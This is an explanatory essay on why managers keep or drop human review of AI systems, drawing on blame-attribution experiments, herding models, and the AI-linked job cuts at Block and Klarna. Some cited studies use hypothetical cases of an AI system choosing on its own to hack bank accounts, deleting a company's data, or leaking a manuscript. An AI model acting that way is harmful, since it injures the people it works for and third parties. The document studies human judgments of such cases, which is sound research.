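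That other participant could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to 4 euros, and had to name an amount for every combination of choice and outcome before learning which had occurred. After a bad outcome, participants gave an average of 85 cents to people who had relied on their own answers and 1.30 euros to people who had delegated to the algorithm. Delegating to a person made almost no difference (73 cents against 83).

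The 44-cent gain from using the algorithm is barely statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether it was larger than the 10-cent gain from using a person. After a good outcome, participants also gave 32 cents more for delegating to the algorithm, although that difference could be due to chance. Participants may have liked others using the algorithm whatever the outcome, which would not be a shift of blame.

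By contrast, observers in an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Gogoll and Uhl, rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person, according to *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026). That experiment used a purely mathematical task, while the later one used visual patterns so that participants would find it plausible that the algorithm could make mistakes.

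In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators give up some of their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly or generously. The cost to evaluators makes their punishment more convincing. Some of the people they judged had first read advice from an AI system or a person, and others had read none. Evaluators punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness and more if it had encouraged generosity. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no difference to the punishment, although evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed AI.

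On this evidence, following bad advice reduces a manager's blame somewhat, but advice from AI reduces it no more than advice from a colleague. People are also punished more harshly for ignoring good advice, which should worry some managers. If an insurer's trial had led to a recommendation to keep human review of large claims, a head of claims who removed it anyway would probably be worse off than one who had never run the trial.

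### Why people hand decisions to AI

Even if delegating to a machine reduces blame, this affects managers' decisions only if they expect it to. Participants in the puzzle experiment apparently didn't expect it to. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The best predictor of delegation was how many puzzles people thought they had got wrong.

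Hüholt and Szech found a clearer preference for AI in two studies with 5,639 participants. Each participant chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child, which was the default, and $7 for vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the choice for one participant in ten. Depending on their group, participants could instead delegate the choice to an AI system or to another participant, and those who did would never learn which charity received the money. In the first study, made up mainly of students, 17% delegated to AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

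Hüholt and Szech conclude that people delegate partly to escape responsibility, and that AI makes this easier because people can persuade themselves it decides well. To test this, they compared real donations with imaginary ones, which carry little responsibility. When the donation was real, participants delegated to AI more often (29.7% against 25.9%) but to a person less often (15.9% against 20.7%). Participants who had the AI option also rated AI's ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real, at 2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked. It was trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

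Participants' stated reasons fit this account less well. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would decide better and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech interpret the claim that AI would decide better as self-justification, and the higher ratings for real donations support this interpretation. But the rise in ratings is small, and many participants may have believed that the AI was good at making such decisions.

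Nobody judged these participants, so delegating could only relieve their own feeling of responsibility. The study therefore can't show whether a board would accept a manager's excuse that the machine was to blame. It does suggest that managers could remove human review in good faith. For example, a head of claims who would rather not be responsible for the decision may interpret mixed trial results too favorably and conclude that the AI system no longer needs checking.

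In a related experiment, reported in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. About 35% involved ChatGPT in the transfer, even though this made the experiment much longer, and they gave the stranger less. Participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so some of those who did may already have planned to give less. However, people with a generous disposition were more likely to involve it, as one would expect if they had a greater need for an excuse to give less.

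### Managers who can blame an adviser

Students and online volunteers don't have to defend their decisions to a superior. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested 143 working managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who each had a budget and at least one subordinate. The managers forecast next year's sales of walking aids after seeing a forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made that forecast bad.

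Managers read in the instructions that if their own forecast missed by more than 10%, they would have to write a justification and the board would question their competence. Some managers could avoid the justification by leaving the adviser's forecast unchanged. A worse forecast cost them little, since accuracy could earn them at most 67 cents on top of a fee of 1.25 euros.

| Adviser | Could the manager escape by blaming the adviser? | Average change to the forecast | Average error |
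|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | No | 5.1% | 17.0% |
| Marketing expert | Yes | 2.8% | 18.4% |
| AI system | No | 5.2% | 17.0% |
| AI system | Yes | 6.0% | 17.0% |

Managers corrected the bad forecast less when they could blame a person for it, but not when they could blame a machine. The exception was managers who felt at ease dealing with AI, who changed the forecast of an AI system they could blame by 4.5%, compared with 6.9% among the others. Aschauer and colleagues take this ease as a sign that the manager considers the system socially competent, and suggest that managers expect their superiors to accept that such a system is to blame.

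Only 23 managers had a human expert they could blame, and neither the gap between expert and AI nor the exception is statistically significant by the usual standard. The rules also don't explain the gap, since they excused a manager who followed the AI system as fully as one who followed the expert. Managers who thought only about the rules would have used both. Perhaps they drew on their experience at work, where a superior may react badly to a manager who blames the software. If so, that experience would be more informative about boards than the rules of the experiment.

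### Experiments in which the human takes more of the blame

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies about a bank employee who processes loans with a partner, either an AI system or another employee. An audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending them more than they could repay, but gave no hint of who had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the employee's).

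The employee received 7 to 14 more points when the partner was an AI system. This held for both serious harm and a filing error, and also when participants imagined themselves as the employee. The best explanation Nyilasy and colleagues found was that people think an AI system has less freedom to act than a human colleague. This belief statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect in the study that measured it.

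The result only partly weakens the excuse that the machine was to blame. People would naturally split responsibility about equally between two employees they knew nothing else about, so these studies show that an AI partner reduces an employee's share by less than a human partner does. The reduction is still substantial, since the employee's share with an AI partner ranged from 48 to about 65 points and an employee working alone would presumably have received all 100. Participants also only stated opinions, and nobody lost money or a job.

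*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a similar tendency to blame the human in a survey of almost 5,000 people about accidents in cars that a human and a machine drive together. When both made mistakes, respondents blamed the human more. When only one did, they blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) reported three studies, with 628 participants, that described a human and a machine acting independently in driving, medicine or war. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and they blamed a machine for this as much as a human. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. A head of claims could therefore shift blame to an AI system only if the system did something plainly wrong and they did not.

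### Mock jurors and a machine that cannot be sued

A court has to place fault on someone who can pay, and an AI system can't pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where the AI's share of the blame goes. They asked each of 199 Americans to act as a juror in two of four accident cases. In one case, an AI system deleted a company's data, and in another, an editor gave an author's manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. The jurors divided fault between the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer (the company that offers it). About 36% put part of the fault on the AI system in at least one case.

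The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the blame again. People handled the AI's share differently, as three jurors who had given identical answers about the manuscript show. One might have expected that share to pass to the deployer, much as an employer answers for an employee.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
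| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| New answer, juror 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| New answer, juror 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| New answer, juror 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had assigned blame to the AI system, jurors shifted some of its share to the victim or the user. Many of those jurors, like juror 2, had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, jurors moved extra blame onto the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts.

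How much blame an insurer bears would depend on its role. If it buys an AI system and uses it to decide claims, it resembles the editor, and some of the blame that jurors first placed on the machine would return to the insurer. If it offers customers an AI system to use, it resembles the deployer, and part of the machine's blame may shift to the customers. These mock jurors answered alone and online, whereas a real jury deliberates before reaching a verdict. They also judged who should bear the loss, not whether anyone should keep their job, so their verdict would affect a head of claims mainly through the board's reaction.

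### Tool, teammate or decider

Part of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in how much the AI system decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their stories, a human and an AI system together hack into bank accounts, and someone loses money as a result. Participants rated the blame of the human and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

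| Who decided what | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the aim and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

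People blame the human when the AI system merely carries out a human's plan, but they blame the AI more when it chooses the harmful method itself. This fits both the loan studies, where participants thought of the AI as a teammate with little freedom, and the puzzle experiment, where the algorithm did the whole job. It also suggests that removing human review makes it easier for managers to blame the AI, because the AI then decides instead of advising. In the table, however, humans who carried out an AI system's plan were not blamed less, and even a human who had asked only for money still received a blame rating of 50.

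People blame the human even less when other parties are involved. Carro and Lagnado told some participants about a developer that had skipped its safety tests. These participants blamed the user less, even though in this version the user had also left the AI system unsupervised, while ratings of the AI itself hardly changed. When the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a program that acts, the user's blame in the second situation fell from 50 to 28. A head of claims whose system comes from several suppliers may therefore have a better excuse than one whose system was built by the company's own engineers.

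Blame also depends on whether the human had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to. Nguyen and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge both for each party in an accident. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one that jurors rated higher on duty and ability received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if jurors had assigned fault at random. Watching the AI system is part of a head of claims' job, whereas the user in the hacking story was an ordinary person with no particular duty to do so.

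How much blame moves to the AI also depends on who is judging. In the loan studies, participants who imagined themselves working with an AI system took 56 points of the responsibility, but gave 64 to a stranger in the same position. Hüholt and Szech cite a similar finding by Dong and Bocian, that people hold AI more responsible for their own misdeeds than for other people's. So a head of claims who is convinced by the excuse that the AI was at fault is likely to overestimate how well it will convince the board. This can affect the decision to drop review, which depends on how much blame the manager expects.

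These distinctions don't explain every difference between the findings. The car survey and the studies by Meier and colleagues both described machines that act with some independence. But people in the car survey blamed the human more when both drivers erred, while people in the other studies held human and machine to the same standard.

### When unreviewed AI becomes normal

If people blame whoever breaks a norm, managers should find it easier to shift blame to an AI system as removing human oversight becomes more common. While most insurers still have an employee sign each claim, a head of claims who drops the signature visibly departs from ordinary care. After a failure, observers can point to that human mistake, and they will probably blame the AI system less. Once most insurers have dropped the signature, the decision no longer stands out, and observers turn to whatever still looks wrong,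 such as an AI system that paid an obviously forged invoice or a supplier that never tested for one.

In this way the two excuses can strengthen each other. The first manager to act can blame only the machine, and that excuse works badly at that stage. Later managers can point to their peers, which also makes blaming the machine more believable. No experiment here tested this directly. The norms in such studies are also rules about how people ought to behave, rather than common habits. If the public or a regulator still expects a person to check, companies across an industry that have stopped checking have all broken the norm, as the tug owners did when they sailed without radios.

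Using AI can also become a norm, and then a person who overrules it is exposed to blame. Suppose an AI system correctly flags an invoice as forged and an employee pays it anyway. The employee has ignored good advice, which evaluators punished most in the experiment by Leib and colleagues. An employee who follows the system and turns out to be wrong can at least point to its advice. Reviewers who understand this will overrule the system less often, and a manager who sees them almost never overrule it may conclude that the reviewers are a waste of money.

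### The decision to remove the reviewer

In the experiments, the human usually made one small decision about a machine someone else had supplied. A head of claims, by contrast, chooses the system, limits what it may pay and decides whether anyone checks it. If the system pays a fraud ring $100 million, the board can accept that the machine made the error and still ask who let it run unchecked.

Participants in the experiments judged how much someone deserved to be blamed or punished, whereas a manager's career depends on what a failure reveals to the board about the manager's ability. In the herding model, a manager who acts on a trial and turns out to be wrong loses reputation because able managers make that mistake less often. That remains true even if everyone agrees that the machine was at fault. Blaming the machine protects a manager's reputation for ability only if it persuades the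 board that an able manager would have trusted the system too, for example because no reasonable test would have found the flaw.

Other differences could make a real board more or less likely to blame the manager. The people who judged the puzzle solvers had a few euros at stake and would never deal with them again. A board knows the manager's record and can read the trial results, so it may be fairer. But it also has to answer to shareholders and regulators, who may want somebody to leave, and removing an AI system wouldn't satisfy them.

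An employee who signs claims is easier to hold responsible. In the loan studies, the share of blame rose for the human working beside the AI system, whose position is much closer to the reviewer's than to the head of claims'. Nguyen and colleagues mention the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which refers to the excessive blame that falls on the nearest human operator. A manager who stops requiring the signature loses the person who would have taken that blame. The managers in the forecasting experiment seemed to sense something like this, since they relied on a human expert to shield them from blame more readily than on an AI system.

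Fear of blame may therefore lead managers to keep human review but make it less effective. If the head of claims cut the review time per claim by 90%, the company would save $2.7 million of its $3 million review budget and still have an employee's name on every payment. It could truthfully report that a person approves every claim, but an employee with so little time would probably miss a forged invoice.

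## How the industry standard holds managers back and later pulls them along

Suppose every insurer has an employee sign each claim, and one head of claims finds in a trial that the AI system does well alone. Dropping the signature would raise the insurer's profit but make the head of claims harder to judge. The insurer's results would depend on how its AI system handles fraud, and no other insurer's results would show whether a bad year was just bad luck.

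Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, showed that this difficulty can make most managers turn down an innovation that is better than the industry standard, the practice that most comparable firms follow. In the model, the innovation is at least as likely as the standard to reach any given level of profit.

### Why average managers keep to the standard

In Zwiebel's model, managers know more about their own ability than employers do. Employers learn about it by comparing managers' results, and the comparison is more accurate for managers who follow the industry standard, because the same shocks affect them all. Managers whose results look bad enough lose their jobs. Managers follow the standard because it gives employers a more accurate measure of them. They don't follow it in order to fail alongside others, since success is always better than failure in this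 model, as Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003) point out in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*.

An invented example, much simpler than the model, shows who wants that accuracy. Heads of claims vary in ability, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point of profit margin. The board can measure a manager's ability with a typical error of 0.5 points if the manager keeps human review like everyone else, and 1.5 points if the manager drops it. To estimate ability, the board multiplies the result by 0.8 if the manager kept review, but by only 0.31 if the manager dropped it, because that measurement is less reliable. It also deducts the extra profit it expects from dropping review. It dismisses anyone whose estimated ability is more than half a point below average. To keep the example simple, the board infers nothing about ability from the choice to keep or drop review.

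| Manager's true ability | Chance of dismissal after keeping review | Chance of dismissal after dropping review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point below average | 77% | 34% |
| Average | 11% | 14% |
| Half a point above average | 1% | 8% |
| 2 points above average | Almost none | 1% |

As in the first section, dropping review earns the manager a $40,000 bonus and dismissal costs the manager $1.5 million, so the bonus is worth up to 2.7 percentage points of extra dismissal risk. Dropping review raises the risk by more than that for the average manager and for the manager half a point above average, so both keep it, although dropping it would make their companies more money. The best manager can risk dropping it because even a badly measured result will probably look good enough. The weakest manager will probably be dismissed if the board measures accurately, and dropping review cuts that risk by more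 than half.

On these numbers, about four managers in ten keep review. If the bonus were only $10,000, more than half would. Zwiebel similarly finds that most managers pass up an innovation that is only slightly better than the standard.

The argument holds only if the comparison between managers is accurate. In the earlier example of eleven insurers, luck varied so much that a board could learn little about a manager from one year's results, even with ten others for comparison. Under the same dismissal rule, an average manager in that example would face a 12% risk of dismissal after keeping review and a 7% risk after dropping it, because a board with very poor information seldom changes its mind enough to dismiss anyone. Claims handling may be like this, since one rare fraud can outweigh years of ordinary results. Zwiebel's reasoning probably describes fund managers, whose returns are published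 daily, better than it describes heads of claims.

The standard can also change. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, explain that managers can be compared more accurately as more of them use the same technology. Once enough have adopted it, later managers prefer it even to an alternative that may be better. If ten of the eleven insurers dropped review, a manager at the one that kept it would be harder to judge than the others, so an average manager there would have a reason to drop it too.

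When a board judges its manager by comparison with other companies, the first few companies add most of the accuracy. In the example of eleven insurers, a board lowers its estimate of the manager after a bad year by 0.50 points if it has no other insurer for comparison, by 0.86 if five others had a normal year, and by 0.92 if all ten did. So once five insurers have dropped review, a sixth can join them with little loss of accuracy. Managers' fear of being hard to judge should therefore discourage the first few insurers from dropping review and encourage the last few to drop it, with little effect on those in between.

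### Failures that people see and waste that they don't

Managers also avoid choices that could fail in public. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, found that managers who want to build a reputation favor relatively safe projects. At an insurer, a large fraud that got past an unreviewed AI system would reach the newspapers, while employees who sign claims without catching anything attract no attention. Keeping human review therefore protects the manager's record even when it costs the company more than it saves, as with the $50 million fraud in the first section.

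Being judged on visible results does not always make managers cautious, however. In *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions*, Hirshleifer (1993) describes incentives to make short-term indicators of success look better and to bring good news forward and delay bad news. Both favor dropping review, because the savings are immediate and any failures may not appear for years. A head of claims whose board watches the budget closely may therefore drop review too soon, while one whose board worries mostly about scandal may keep it too long. Hirshleifer also describes managers imitating what observers see the best managers do, which could favor either keeping or dropping review, depending on what admired insurers are doing at the time.

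A manager's caution can even benefit the company's owners by making borrowing cheaper. Suppose an insurer has $100 million and owes its policyholders $90 million. It could take a gamble that is equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $30 million. The gamble loses $5 million on average, but the owners would keep $30 million if it succeeded and could lose only their $10 million if it failed, so the average value of their stake rises from $10 million to $15 million. Policyholders and lenders bear the rest of the loss. A manager who fears for their reputation refuses the gamble, which is why Hirshleifer and Thakor conclude that such managers act more as lenders would want. Lenders who expect this can charge less interest, and the owners may gain more from that than they lose by missing the gamble. Dropping human review to save money could be a gamble of this kind for an insurer close to failure.

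The way a company pays its managers can reverse the effect. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) summarizes a model by Holmström and Ricart i Costa in which managers can veto projects. If pay follows the market's current estimate of a manager's ability, the manager vetoes too many projects, much as Holmström's earlier model predicts. If the company guarantees that pay will never fall, the manager approves too many, and the company has to ration project funding. By the same logic, a head of claims with a guaranteed salary and little fear of dismissal might drop human review even when the evidence for doing so is weak.

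### Caution that has nothing to do with careers

Rasmusen himself argues that a company can be right to reject an innovation that looks better than its current practice, even if managers care only about profit. Estimates contain errors, and an idea that looks unusually good has usually benefited from an error in its favor, so its true value is probably lower than the estimate.

Suppose the current practice is worth 100, new ideas are worth 90 on average, and both the value of new ideas and the errors in estimating them have a normal distribution. The company should adopt an idea only if its estimated value exceeds

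100 + (error variance / variance of new ideas) × (100 − 90).

If the ideas and the errors each have a standard deviation of 15, an idea's estimated value has to reach 110. If the standard deviation of the errors is only 5, 101 is enough. So a head of claims who wants the board to approve dropping review can lower the estimate needed by running a larger and more careful trial.

The argument assumes that the company knows how well its current practice works and that the practice is better than an average untested idea. Both assumptions seem reasonable for an insurer that has reviewed claims for decades. Rasmusen adds that successful companies should be the most cautious, since they have the most to lose from a change, while unlucky ones should abandon their current practice and start over. Companies that can quickly undo a change may also be right to try it just to see what happens. An insurer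 can easily restore review while the reviewers still work there, but not a year after they have left.

So a board that rejects an idea after a promising trial may simply be allowing for the chance that the result was luck. In Rasmusen's account, what rivals do affects this caution only if their results reveal something about the idea, while in Zwiebel's model rivals' choices matter even without such results. A manager who stopped being cautious once several rivals dropped review, without any news of how they had fared, would therefore be a better example of career concerns.

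### What happens when the standard moves

The following example is invented and does not come from a published model. It combines a manager's fear of failing alone with the fear of looking old-fashioned. Let *n* be the share of comparable insurers that have dropped human review. Dropping review leads to a failure 5% of the time. A failure does 100 − 80*n* points of damage to the manager's career, on an arbitrary scale, which is 100 points if no other insurer has dropped review and 20 if all of them have. Keeping review does 4*n* points of damage, because an insurer that still employs reviewers looks more old-fashioned as others drop theirs.

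The manager's expected loss from dropping review is 5% of 100 − 80*n*, or 5 − 4*n*. The manager drops it when 5 − 4*n* is less than 4*n*, which means *n* is above 0.625. If investors also reward the manager with 2 points for dropping it, the condition becomes 3 − 4*n* < 4*n*, and the threshold falls to 0.375.

| Share of peers without review | Cost of keeping review | Cost of dropping review | Cost of dropping it with the investors' reward |
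|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

With or without the reward, the industry can settle with either every insurer reviewing claims or none doing so, because no manager wants to be the only one to differ from the rest. Any mix of the two is unstable. Without the reward, if 60% of insurers have dropped review, a manager loses 2.6 by dropping it and 2.4 by keeping it, so managers return to review until all of them have it. At 65%, the two losses are reversed and review disappears.

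Neither fear alone is enough to make managers drop review in this example. If boards punished a shared failure as harshly as one company's failure alone, the penalty for dropping review would always be 5, and the penalty for keeping it would never exceed 4. If no manager minded seeming behind the times, there would be no penalty for keeping review and a penalty of at least 1 for dropping it. In either case, managers would keep review whatever their peers did. With the investors' reward, one of the fears is enough on its own, but only after three-quarters of the industry has dropped review.

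The calculation leaves out the company's profit. Suppose review costs each insurer $3 million a year. If a failure costs $100 million, the expected loss from dropping review is $5 million, so the company should keep it. If a failure costs $40 million, the expected loss is $2 million, so the company should drop it. Managers face the same personal consequences in both cases, so an industry can end up without review it needs, at a net loss of $2 million per insurer each year, or with review it doesn't need, wasting $1 million per insurer.

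A temporary reward can have permanent effects. Suppose 40% of insurers have dropped review when investors become enthusiastic about AI. The enthusiasm leads managers at the other insurers to prefer dropping it too. If it fades after 70% have dropped review, the rest still follow, because above 62.5% managers prefer to drop review even without the reward. To bring review back after it had disappeared, a regulator would have to raise the expected penalty for going without it by more than 3 points, which means raising the penalty for a shared failure from 20 to over 80.

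Auriol and Benaim found in *Standardization in Decentralized Economies* that when people dislike being incompatible with others, a standard always emerges eventually. Sometimes it is an inferior one, and official action can then help. People who don't mind incompatibility do not get stuck with an inferior standard. Heads of claims can get stuck in the same way because they fear being the odd one out.

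Managers differ in how many other insurers must drop human review before they will, which makes the outcome hard to predict. Of ten heads of claims, one might drop it alone, another after one insurer has done so, another after two, and so on, until all ten have dropped it. But if the manager who was waiting for one insurer waits for two instead, only the first insurer drops it. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, studied such chains for practices whose benefits are hard to measure, such as cutting staff. In their model, companies adopt a practice even when they know that it has gone badly for others. Publicity about one insurer's losses might therefore not stop the rest.

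New England banks around 1990 come close to a real case of an industry that waited and then moved together. According to Devenow and Welch's summary of research by Raghuram Rajan, the banks went many quarters without setting aside more money for bad loans, despite mounting losses from troubled borrowers. Once the Bank of New England did so, almost all the others followed immediately. Rajan's explanation is that admitting bad loans harms a banker's reputation less when other banks admit theirs. The other banks may also have learned something about the local economy from the announcement, and Devenow and Welch mention an information cascade as another possible explanation. The parallel with AI is closest for insurers that have already dropped human review and are hiding the mistakes that followed. They might all keep quiet until one of them admitted its losses, and then bring their reviewers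 back within weeks.

### Who drops review first

In the invented example, when every insurer has human review, a manager who drops it loses 5 points, while keeping it loses none. A manager who drops it first must therefore face different losses or gain something the example leaves out.

Managers who expect to lose their jobs anyway have little to fear from another failure, like the weakest managers in Zwiebel's model and the analysts who became bolder after falling behind. Zwiebel's early movers also include the very best managers, so other insurers will find their results hard to interpret. A success may only show that an outstanding manager can run claims without review, and a failure may only show that a poor manager can't. An average head of claims who treats those results as a fair test could join an information cascade started by unusually good or bad managers.

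Other managers gain by standing out. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when no other expert is able, as when several heads of claims compete for one senior job. If that advantage is large enough, the expert who decides second contradicts the first.

In the earlier example of managers A and B, suppose A has dropped review, B's trial was unfavorable, and observers expect B to act on it. If B also drops review, observers will on average see a 37% chance that both managers are able and a 19% chance that only B is. If B keeps review, they will see no chance that both are able and a 33% chance that only B is. B therefore does better by keeping review if being one of two able managers is worth less than about 40% as much as being the only one. If it is worth less than about 9% as much, B keeps review even when both trials were favorable,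 and B's company loses the benefit of the evidence. In an industry where everyone still has review, the same desire to stand out would lead an ambitious manager to drop it.

Newcomers may also be bold because they want to look like fast learners, as managers do in the model in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996). These managers begin by exaggerating their own information, and later become too reluctant to change their investments when new information arrives. A new head of claims might drop review after one good trial, and a long-serving one might refuse to restore it after several bad months, since changing course would suggest that the original decision was wrong. But the young fund managers and inexperienced analysts discussed earlier stayed closer to their peers than older colleagues did. Perhaps newcomers are bold mainly where there is no consensus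 to contradict.

Founders who control their companies have the strongest position. Their boards can't easily dismiss them, and if they own many shares, they keep a good part of the profit from being right. Their decisions are also the ones other executives hear about.

### Block's job cuts

On February 26, 2026, the payments company Block, which runs Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Jack Dorsey, its founder and chief executive, said AI tools let smaller teams do more. Block was not the first company to cut jobs with AI in mind. Salesforce had already reduced its customer support staff by 4,000, according to Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*. But Dorsey was unusually open about the reason and predicted that within a year "the majority of companies" would make similar changes.

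Such a prediction can be self-fulfilling. A manager who drops review today may not have a failure for years, so the penalty depends on how many peers will have dropped it by then. In the invented example, a manager who expects a bare majority to drop review would still keep it, because the threshold is 62.5%. The investors' reward lowers the threshold to 37.5%, so the same manager would drop it. The person making the prediction also benefits if everyone else follows, because the penalty for a failure falls from 100 to 20. Dorsey may still have made his prediction simply because he believed it.

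Investors appeared to reward Block for the layoffs. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* that the shares closed at $54.53 before the announcement and reached nearly $69 in trading that evening. They kept most of the gain, finishing the next day 16% higher, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*.

Block published its quarterly results on the same day, which makes the jump harder to interpret. Gross profit had risen 24% from a year earlier, but adjusted earnings of 65 cents a share matched analysts' expectations and revenue came very close, which suggests that the past quarter explains little of the jump. Block's forecast for 2026 was better than some analysts had expected, but it reflected both the growth of the business and the savings from the cuts, so nobody can say how much of the jump was a reward for replacing people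 with AI. Investors might also have welcomed the savings without any AI. Block had already cut 8% of its staff in 2023 and another 8% in 2024, and Dorsey acknowledged that it had hired too many people during the pandemic.

Later results have not hurt Dorsey's reputation. In August, he said that Block was developing products faster with nearly half its staff gone and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this almost entirely to Cash App's lending, with consumer loans up 40% to $19 billion, and also reports rising loan losses and large legal charges. The day after the results, the shares rose another 15% to $87.63, about 60% above their price before the cuts, according to SmartArena's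 *Block* (2026). An executive who looks only at the share price could conclude that Dorsey was right about AI, even though much of the profit came from lending more money.

Cutting jobs is also different from removing human review. A lender can dismiss half of its staff and still have an employee approve every large loan, or keep everyone and let an AI system lend unchecked. Block's announcement did not say which decisions its AI systems would make alone. With fewer people left, each check takes a larger share of their time, so the cuts may make it more tempting to drop review later. If other companies copy Block, their reason may not be fear of looking backward. The economist Anton Korinek told Fortune that competition might lead others to follow once a few companies had started.

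*AI skill herding and capital investment* (Masi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence on what investors reward. It compared companies' job advertisements and their employees' actual skills with those of their peers. Companies attracted more investment when they advertised for similar AI skills to their peers, but not when their existing employees had similar skills. Among companies near centers of AI expertise, the result also depended on the strength of their technical staff. For one that normally attracts $1 million a year in equity investment, following its peers was associated with about $630,000 more if that staff was strong and about $510,000 less if it was not. Investors in this study responded to what they could see. If they treat human review the same way, a company could attract more investment by announcing ambitious AI plans while its employees still sign off on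 every claim.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna's experience should have made other executives more careful. According to Masi and colleagues, the payments company replaced 700 customer service positions with AI assistants, customers received worse answers, and the company began rehiring people. Their source is another company's blog, so the details are uncertain. Klarna also kept its AI assistant, so the return to human staff was only partial.

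Klarna's co-founder, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was still chief executive when the company listed its shares in New York in September 2025, months after it had begun hiring human agents again. Other companies did not share Klarna's failure, so shared blame can't explain why he kept his job. His standing as a founder may have helped, and so may the nature of the mistake, which annoyed customers but did not injure anyone or lose $100 million at once. Being a co-founder did not save Kyle Vogt's job at Cruise after a serious injury and a quarrel with regulators.

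Replacing customer service agents is closer to removing human review than Block's cuts were, because an agent who talks to a customer can notice and correct a wrong answer. It still differs from no longer having a person sign off on claims, because the mistakes are easier to discover. Klarna could discover its mistake quickly because customers complain about bad answers within days, whereas a fraud ring that has found a weakness in an AI system has good reason to keep quiet about it.

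Despite Klarna's example, Dorsey cut far more jobs the following year. This is consistent with Rosenkopf and Abrahamson's bandwagon model, although Dorsey may just have thought, correctly, that AI had improved since Klarna tried it.

A hired head of claims would find it harder to reverse course as Klarna did. Bringing the reviewers back means asking the board for $3 million a year and explaining why letting them go was a mistake. The manager may prefer to wait until another insurer has done it, as the New England banks waited for one of them to admit its losses.

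## Why decision-makers override AI to show their own skill

The head of claims decides whether employees keep checking the AI system, but those employees also have their own careers to consider. A reviewer who approves every recommendation may be doing what the company needs but will struggle to justify the job, and disagreeing with the system occasionally is one way to look useful.

Most explanations of why people resist algorithms are psychological. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) showed that rational workers would resist them too if employers judged skill partly by whether a worker follows the algorithm. In the model, less skilled workers sometimes override an algorithm that they know is more likely to be right than they are.

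### Why weak reviewers sometimes overrule a better system

Weitzner's model covers any worker who makes a forecast with an algorithm's help. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the worker reviews doubtful repair invoices, half of which are forged. The AI system judges 80% of the invoices correctly. Half of the reviewers are good and would judge 90% correctly on their own, while the other half are weak and would judge only 60% correctly. Reviewers know whether they are good or weak, unlike the managers in the herding model, but the head of claims doesn't. The head of claims sees the system's verdict and the reviewer's, later learns whether the invoice was forged, and then revises the estimated chance that the reviewer is good. Reviewers care only about that estimate.

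Without an AI system, reviewers would report honestly, because being right would be the only way to look good. With a system, the company would want good reviewers to trust their own judgment and weak ones to follow the system, which would make 85% of verdicts correct. But if only good reviewers overrode the system, a single override would prove that a reviewer was good, even if the override was a mistake, so weak reviewers would start overriding too.

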